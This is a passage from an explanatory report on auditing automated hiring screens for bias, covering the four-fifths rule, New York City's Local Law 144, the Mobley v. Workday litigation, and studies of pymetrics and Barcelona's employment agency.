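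*Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023) found that gender-neutral wording in Spanish-language ads for technology jobs attracted more women. The wording may have changed how women expected the employer to treat them, or it may have just made the job more appealing. Neither study tests whether people drop out because a screen judges their group less accurately.

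Expecting rejection could also discourage people from training for a job. If so, the group's skill would eventually fall, and even accurate performance records would appear to justify the low scores. Rejection can have the same effect by denying people the experience they need. Chien and colleagues describe this problem in US consumer credit, where about 26 million people have no credit history and so struggle to get the loan they need to build one.

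When discouraged people stop applying, the employer's figures may improve. Suppose the less skilled half of group B stops applying. Almost none of them would have passed, so the number who pass barely changes while the number of applicants halves. The group's pass rate rises from 11.5% to about 22.5%, slightly above group A's 21.2%, although the score still deducts 0.5 from every group B applicant.

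## Comparing pass rates between groups

An employer that checks its screen for bias usually starts by comparing pass rates between groups, because it can do so without knowing anyone's skill. US regulators have relied on this comparison since the 1970s, and New York City has required a version of it since 2023.

### The four-fifths rule

When there are more than two groups, an auditor gets each group's impact ratio by dividing its pass rate by the highest group's pass rate. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the running example is 0.54 (11.5% ÷ 21.2%), so an auditor would flag the screen.

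The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". One weakness is that it ignores the number of applicants. If 11 of 50 people pass from group A and 6 of 50 from group B, the ratio is 0.55, but five people could easily account for the gap by luck. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which estimates how often chance would produce so large a gap if both groups were equally likely to pass. A common version divides the gap in pass rates by its standard error:

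standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the pass rate of both groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. By convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. With 50 applicants in each group, the gap of 10 percentage points is 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant. With 1,000 in each group and the pass rates of the running example, the gap is 5.9 standard errors, and chance is not a believable explanation.

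The ratio and the test can also disagree in the other direction. If 50,000 people apply from each group and the pass rates are 21.2% and 20.6%, the gap is statistically significant but the ratio is 0.97. Most auditors would want both the ratio and the test result. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, reports both, along with the size of each group, and treats ratios close to 0.80 with caution.

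The Guidelines allow for some of these problems. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference in pass rates is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying. An employer whose ratio improved because group B's applicants had given up could therefore still be found to have caused adverse impact.

Lowering the cutoff raises the ratio, so an employer can also satisfy the four-fifths rule by being less selective. With the same biased score and a cutoff of −1.0, 79% of group A and 66% of group B would pass, a ratio of 0.83.

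### Equal pass rates, unequal chances

A screen can have an impact ratio of exactly 1.0 and still reject skilled people from one group far more often. Suppose the noise in group B's scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the deduction is 0.442 instead of 0.5. The two biases then cancel out in the pass rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Skill 0 passes | 9.1% | 16.8% |
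| Skill 1 passes | 50.0% | 38.4% |
| Skill 2 passes | 90.9% | 64.5% |
| Skill 3 passes | 99.6% | 85.1% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Mean skill of those who pass | 1.09 | 0.76 |

Of every 1,000 applicants, the cutoff removes 44 skilled people from group A and 76 from group B. Less skilled members of group B with lucky scores pass in their place. The two groups' pass rates are therefore identical, and an auditor who compares them can't find a difference with any significance test.

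If the employer then raised the cutoff to 2.0, the audit would suggest that the wrong group was disadvantaged. Group A's pass rate would fall to 5.5% and group B's to 8.8%, giving group A an impact ratio of 0.62. Yet an applicant of skill 3 would pass 90.9% of the time in group A and only 64.5% in group B.

Unequal pass rates also do not prove that a score is biased. The ratio of pass rates is 0.54 both in World 1, where the score is biased, and in World 2, where it is fair.

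### The ratio as a demand for proof

A defender of the ratio can accept all of this and reply that it was never supposed to measure skill. In US law, a low ratio is the starting point for an argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, covers disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one race or sex. Once applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

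The Supreme Court established the principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing marks on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White ones. Because of that disparity, the company had to show that the requirements were related to the work, and it failed to do so. Nobody had to establish how skilled the excluded workers were.

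The law also applies this reasoning to each stage of selection separately. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its White ones and argued that the final result was fair. The Court rejected that defence because the promotions did not help the people who had failed the test.

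This is a good answer to the complaint that unequal pass rates prove nothing, but it is less convincing as a way to catch biased scores. In the variant with equal pass rates, nothing triggers the demand for proof. Even when proof is demanded, a biased score may pass. One common way to show that a test is job-related is to correlate its scores with job performance. In the original example, the correlation between score and skill is 0.80 within each group. With two groups of equal size and every applicant's skill measured, the deduction would lower the overall correlation only to 0.78. An employer could truthfully report that its score predicts performance very well even though the cutoff removed half of group B's skilled applicants.

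Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. Even an employer that knew about the 0.5-point deduction could not add it back for one group, so it would have to find a better score.

### What Local Law 144 asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

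The audit reports results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it only gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

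The median is a strange cutoff for a screen, since few employers pass half of their applicants. In the running example, with groups of equal size, the median score is −0.25. About 58% of group A and 42% of group B score above it, a ratio of 0.73. The ratio is 0.54 at the cutoff that decides who gets an interview. With a deduction of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the published ratio, measured at the median, would be 0.83, above four-fifths, while the ratio at the real cutoff would be 0.70. If group B's scores were only noisier, with no deduction, half of each group would score above the median and the audit would show equal pass rates.

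Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores for this reason. Employers set their own thresholds. The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers and many kinds of jobs, so an employer can comply by publishing an audit with little or no data from its own hiring.

The audit does not require any measure of skill or job performance, or any check on what happens to applicants after the automated stage. It does not include people who never applied, and it does not cover age or disability. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

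### How the law has worked

Few employers have published an audit. In a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer has wide discretion to decide whether its software counts as a covered tool. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

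Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they did find, 96% were above 0.8. Galdón-Clavell gives this as the share of audits that passed, but it is the share of ratios, and one audit contains many. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits in their larger collection included at least one ratio below 0.8.

Assembling that collection took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public register and some employers overwrite old audits with new ones at the same web address. It contains 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, covering 116 audits. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

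All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with such a ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

The quality of the data varied widely. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real applicants. Some employers also reported identical results, probably because their reports used the same analysis of pooled data.

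Missing information about applicants' race and sex is a more general problem. It affected 83% of the audits, and in several the applicants of unknown group far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question. If *x* people are of unknown group, then:

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

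Suppose 100 known members of a group applied and 20 passed, while the best-performing group's rate was 25%. The audit reports a ratio of 0.80. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 47%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.87. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8.

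The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a large share for audits that companies have presented as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

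Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the law's first two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

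### The wider legal position in late 2026

Federal agencies in the United States have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible". He directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and directed the Attorney General and the chair of the EEOC to reassess pending cases that relied on disparate-impact liability. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII itself.

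An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private applicants can still sue under the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The four-fifths rule has less legal force because it comes from agency guidelines that do not bind the courts. Withdrawing those guidelines would remove a familiar benchmark and the agencies' own standards for proving that a test is job-related, but it would not end anyone's right to sue over a disparity, which comes from the statute.

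Some states ask for more than a comparison of pass rates. California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years. Under these regulations, the quality, scope and recency of an employer's bias testing are relevant in a discrimination case, as is the employer's response to the results. An employer that tested superficially, or ignored the results of a good test, is therefore in a weaker position. But the regulations do not require anyone to find out how skilled the rejected applicants were.

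The European Union's AI Act instead classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The software's provider must manage risks, examine training data for possible bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent staff to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU law has no numerical equivalent of the four-fifths rule, although its long-standing concept of indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact.

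These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. They could reveal more about how a score was built than Local Law 144 does, though not what the rejected applicants were able to do.

### Mobley v. Workday

A major American case on automated screening shows how hard it is for rejected applicants to get even pass rates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards, met the requirements and was rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes one application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job whose requirements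 allegedly matched those of the contract job he already had at the same company.

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the discrimination laws do not apply to it. The court disagreed, at least on the facts Mobley alleged, because the laws cover an employer's agents and Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Judge Rita Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly removed everyone from historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that nobody would be liable for it in that case unless agents could be.

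Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that the court's decision distinguished Workday's AI from criteria that the employer chose. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. An applicant who fails a plain filter set by the employer, such as a threshold, would therefore have to pursue the employer.

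To bring a disparate-impact claim, applicants have to identify a specific practice, show a disparity and show that the practice caused it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises how Mobley met this standard in July 2024. The practice was screening by algorithm, the disparity was his repeated rejections, and the number and timing of those rejections made it plausible that software had rejected him for reasons other than his qualifications. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

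That was enough to begin a case but would be weak evidence at trial, because one person's rejections do not establish a group's pass rate. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer per 13 applications. If each of 100 applications had that chance, independently of the others, about one person in 2,600 would receive 100 rejections. Real chances differ between people and jobs, so such runs must be more common, and among so many applicants bad luck alone would produce some of them.

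Comparing pass rates between groups requires applicant records, which the plaintiffs have struggled to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which the customer owns its content. Two months later, according to Strydom, the court also found that Workday does not possess the data, which is stored on its servers in password-protected accounts that it may not freely open. The plaintiffs can demand the records from employers instead, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the companies the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday.

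Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. The magistrate judge held that the results are privileged because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. But she ordered Workday to produce the demographic reports on its own workforce that it files with the government, because it uses the same tools to hire. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing to get the same protection. If many do so, outsiders may never see the most informative tests.

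In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to other applicants aged 40 and over, and more than 15,000 have joined. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes this provisional approval as the first of two steps, with a stricter review after the parties have exchanged evidence. Unlike the race claim, the age claim also faces a dispute over who can sue. Two federal appeals courts have held in other cases that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Judge Lin has ruled that applicants can, and that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

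On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action as well. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the AI can reproduce existing biases. They also argue that an applicant's college can reveal their race, as with Mobley's, the historically Black Morehouse College. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools evaluate qualifications.

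Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises. Workday opposes the class action in one and asks the court to break up the age collective in the other. It says that the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It also says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

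Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The missing age analysis is a serious gap in a case whose largest certified group is defined by age, and it is partly a result of who holds the records. Without applicants' ages, or a substitute such as graduation dates, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

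Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses, so applicants would report these outcomes whether or not the features were biased. A better test would compare each group's pass rates at the two sets of employers, or at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. That would require the employers' applicant records. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

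## What the records of two deployed systems showed

Court cases and published audits have given outsiders little data on how screening tools treat real applicants. In 2026 researchers published two studies that used internal records. One covers more than three million people who played a vendor's assessment games for 156 employers. The other follows candidates through a public employment agency in Barcelona.

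### How pymetrics screens applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a company that sells game-based assessments. Employers send applicants to its platform to play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 receive a "recommend" and the others a "do not recommend".

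The score therefore measures how closely an applicant plays like the staff the employer picked. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), employers pick "top performers". Label bias can enter the model if supervisors underrate one group and pick fewer of its members.

The data cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and the models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average. That is about 1,400 people per position, far more than an employer is likely to interview, so most employers presumably applied a stricter cutoff later. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on that step. In the running example, a stricter cutoff makes the impact ratio worse, so the gaps among people who reached an interview could be larger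 than the gaps at the 0.5 cutoff.

### The gap that pooling hides

With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), above the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.80.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. With hundreds of positions to test, some would fail by chance, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

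| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had passed at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

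The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on race, not of all 1,746. Without the correction for chance, the figure would be 17.6%. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* reports 15% and 26% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact, so the 11,513 missing recommendations imply a pass rate about 29 percentage points below the top group's. The equivalent gap for Asian applicants is about 25 points.

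Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the screen treats the groups almost alike for nine of the jobs.

| | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine jobs | 60% | 58% | 0.97 |
| The tenth job | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| All ten jobs pooled | 60% | 55.2% | 0.92 |

Group B's applicants for the tenth job had half the chance that group A's had. The pooled ratio still looks fine because the other nine jobs outweigh the tenth, but how group B was treated in those nine jobs doesn't help the applicants for the tenth.

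Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In an interview in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She said this was roughly the pattern they found. The paper's figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants.

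Pooling can create a gap as well as hide one. If 80% of each group passes the screen for one job and 20% of each group passes for another, the group that applies mostly to the second job will have a much lower pooled pass rate, even though the groups' pass rates are equal within each job.

Grouping positions by occupation did not reveal most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 cutoff, but 16.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact against them. Adverse impact by sex was rare, with 17 positions having it against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure is higher partly because comparing more groups tends to raise the top rate, which is the benchmark for the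 other groups.

A fair score could produce the same gaps, as in World 2, so none of these figures shows that the score understates anyone's skill. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predict success.

The cause of the gaps is also unknown. Bana told Smith she guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and she said that risk aversion looks different for someone at the poverty line. She also suspected that the employees used as models of success were not very diverse. Either problem could bias the score, but testing for it would require job-performance data.

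### Why earlier audits found no problem

At least three earlier checks of pymetrics had been favourable. In one, the company's own researchers examined 60 models that it built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020 and used to screen about 400,000 candidates. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across jobs. The average is reassuring, but if the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have been below 0.8, close to the share that Bommasani and colleagues later found.

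In summer 2020, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues from Northeastern University audited the code that pymetrics used to build its models. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* confirmed that the code tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release. The team tried to trick the code with doctored data, for example by overrepresenting White men among an employer's successful staff. Each time, the code either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed the test.

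Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit. The university published the contract, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees were co-authors of the version that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), which lists pymetrics among its keywords, called on the conference to do more about conflicts of interest than have individuals disclose their funding.

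The funding is a fair reason for caution, but a simpler explanation for the different answers is that the two studies tested different groups of people. The Northeastern team checked whether models passed a test on a "bias set", a sample of past players who had stated their sex and race. Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who actually applied for each job. A model can pass on the first group and fail on the second if, say, the Black applicants for a trading job play differently from Black players in general. The software also searches through many possible models for one that passes, and some may pass the bias set partly by luck. The audit did not cover whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, or the company's yearly checks of models in use, which might have caught such failures.

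Wilson and colleagues found one possible source of unequal noise. When a player's results were incomplete, the software filled each gap with the median value for all players, and Black players tended to have more gaps. The auditors tried more accurate ways of filling the gaps and found little change in the impact ratios. This answers their question about impact ratios, but it does not show that the score measured Black players as well as it measured other players.

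The third check was the audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. BABL AI reviewed pymetrics' own calculations on data from 2022, the last year of Bommasani and colleagues' study. The ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the audit result was "PASS". The calculations pooled all the jobs in the sample and left out 200,486 applicants of unknown sex and race.

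Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reports a later audit of the same kind, in which Black applicants had the highest pass rate of any large group in 2024, at 59.0%, and the ratio for Asian applicants was 0.914. The models may have improved, but the audit again gives no results for individual positions, so an employer cannot tell from it whether the gaps have closed. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

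### Rejection by every employer

Because pymetrics gives each applicant a single identity across employers, Bommasani and colleagues could track the same person's results across several job applications. They use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where the models recommend someone for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten.

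The models are likely to agree because the company stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for 330 days, so a second employer receives a new calculation from the same data. Occasionally the calculation is the same too, because 42 models served more than one company. Lichtenberg's claim that applicants to two pymetrics customers get "the same score, twice" is true only when the customers share a model, and very few people in the data applied to such a pair.

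To judge whether 4% is high, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere if each decision were independent. Suppose every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data. The chance of four independent rejections would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%, and of ten, about one in 6,000. The researchers' more careful baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate. Systemic rejection was significantly more common than this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

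They then applied the same method to a correspondence test, in which Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and other key characteristics as coming from one person. Among the "people" with four applications, 28.9% received no callbacks, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. Over the whole dataset, the difference from the baseline was not significant. They conclude that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

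The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few lasting differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in skill, so accurate employers will often reject the same people even if they never share any data. If two employers each passed the top half of applicants on the running example's score, with separate noise and no deduction, about 36% of applicants would fail both screens, compared with 25% if the decisions were independent. Some of the agreement among pymetrics models could therefore reflect correct judgements that a person did not suit the jobs, but nobody can tell how much without performance data.

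Shared errors matter more for hidden skill than shared correct judgements do. In the running example, an applicant of skill 2 in group B fails the screen 25.2% of the time. If a second employer measured the applicant afresh, the chance of failing both screens would be 6.4% with an equally biased score and 2.3% with a score that had no deduction. If the second employer instead reused the first one's score and cutoff, the chance would still be 25.2%, however many other employers did the same. Most pymetrics customers fall between these cases, because they use different models that all depend on one session of games.

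When employers judge applicants separately, someone whom one employer wrongly rejects may get a job elsewhere and build a record that shows the first screen was wrong. If all the employers share the same error, none hires the person and no such record exists. Bone and colleagues' finding that language models agree more after post-training raises the same concern, but pymetrics' data come from real applications.

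### What if people applied more widely?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether the people whom the models always rejected had simply applied for the wrong jobs. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 applicants. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11%.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same jobs. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list. A person needed 25 applications before the chance of being rejected every time fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

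The simulation suggests that complete exclusion is unlikely, at least for people with the time to apply widely. But in the real data, 84% of people applied for only one pymetrics position, and a recommendation only puts them in front of a recruiter. The simulation also shows that researchers can reconstruct how software would have judged people for jobs they never applied for, which is impossible with human interviewers.

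The 4% figure is less reliable than the simulation or the result for four applications. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, while 35,712 people applied for four.

About 60% of applicants had no race data, either because they chose not to give it or because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted adverse impact. They certainly undercounted the applications involved, but their estimate of the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if people who state their race play the games differently from people who don't.

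The researchers also treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. That is plausible for positions with thousands of applicants, but they did not see employers' final decisions. They cite a study of smaller applicant pools in which people in the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. The data come from one vendor, whose games differ greatly from résumé screening. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where the U.S. four-fifths rule has no legal force.

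### An employment agency in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell's August 2026 audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, looked at a whole hiring process in which software played only a part. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue.
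5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes the final choice.

The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. This difference was not statistically significant, so an auditor who compared only those totals would have found nothing wrong.

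Galdón-Clavell found gaps between men and women after separating the shortlisting results by pay and working hours. For jobs that paid less than €15,000, men and women were almost equally likely to be shortlisted. Between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. Above €24,000, the ratio was 0.83. The ratio for full-time jobs was 0.76, while women did slightly better than men in part-time jobs.

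The gap between men and women was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, with 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women reaching the shortlist. The records contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, but the agency does not record which filters they use.

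It also does not record whom a search leaves out, so nobody can calculate a pass rate for that stage. Suppose 200 women and 100 men on the register suit a vacancy, the search returns 50 of each, and the analyst shortlists 10 of each. Only 5% of the suitable women would reach the shortlist, compared with 10% of the suitable men, but the agency's records would show a pass rate of 20% for both groups. The pymetrics data at least include the score of everyone a model rejected.

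The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap in percentage points even if women's relative chances stayed the same. But with roughly equal numbers of men and women, the figures imply that the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. The data do not show why women's relative chances improved, and an audit of a single year would have missed the change.

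Some of the more striking results come from small groups. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of the 285 non-binary candidates, or about ten people, compared with 11.9% of men. The audit also gives a rate of 0.077% for non-EU candidates whom the agency forwarded to employers, and puts the size of that group at 242. Those numbers cannot both refer to the same group, because 0.077% of 242 is less than one person. Galdón-Clavell treats both sets of results as indicative only.

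The larger problem is that the data do not cover candidates' skills or work experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts matched people to vacancies, but differences in experience still could. Most groups of candidates with higher qualifications reached the shortlist about 40% less often than those who had only finished secondary school. This result is hard to interpret because analysts may have wrongly passed over capable people, or the vacancies may have been entry-level jobs that did not suit graduates.

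### Records of decisions without records of skill

Access to internal records let both studies find gaps that overall pass rates hid. It also let Bommasani and colleagues follow individuals across employers and rerun the models, which the plaintiffs in the Workday case cannot do without applicant data. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics barred them from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended in December 2025, so another team would need the company's permission to check the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

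Neither study could estimate a true positive rate, because neither had data on how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Performance records for the people hired would have helped only in part. Even if the employers had assessed every Black applicant whom pymetrics recommended, the upper and lower bounds on the share of Black applicants who were qualified would still be 47.5 percentage points apart.

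The Barcelona agency could not calculate even that range for its search stage, because it does not know how many people the search excluded. It also does not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist, so its hiring figures may be incomplete.

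## Rescoring altered applications and comparing the performance of hires

An auditor cannot tell from pass rates whether they are in World 1, where the score deducts half a point from every member of group B, or World 2, where the score is fair and group B's applicants are less skilled. Sometimes the auditor can find out by changing only the information on an application that indicates the applicant's group, then rescoring it. The score changes in World 1 and stays the same in World 2. The auditor can also wait until the employer has hired people from both groups and compare how well they do the job.

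### From invented applicants to rescoring

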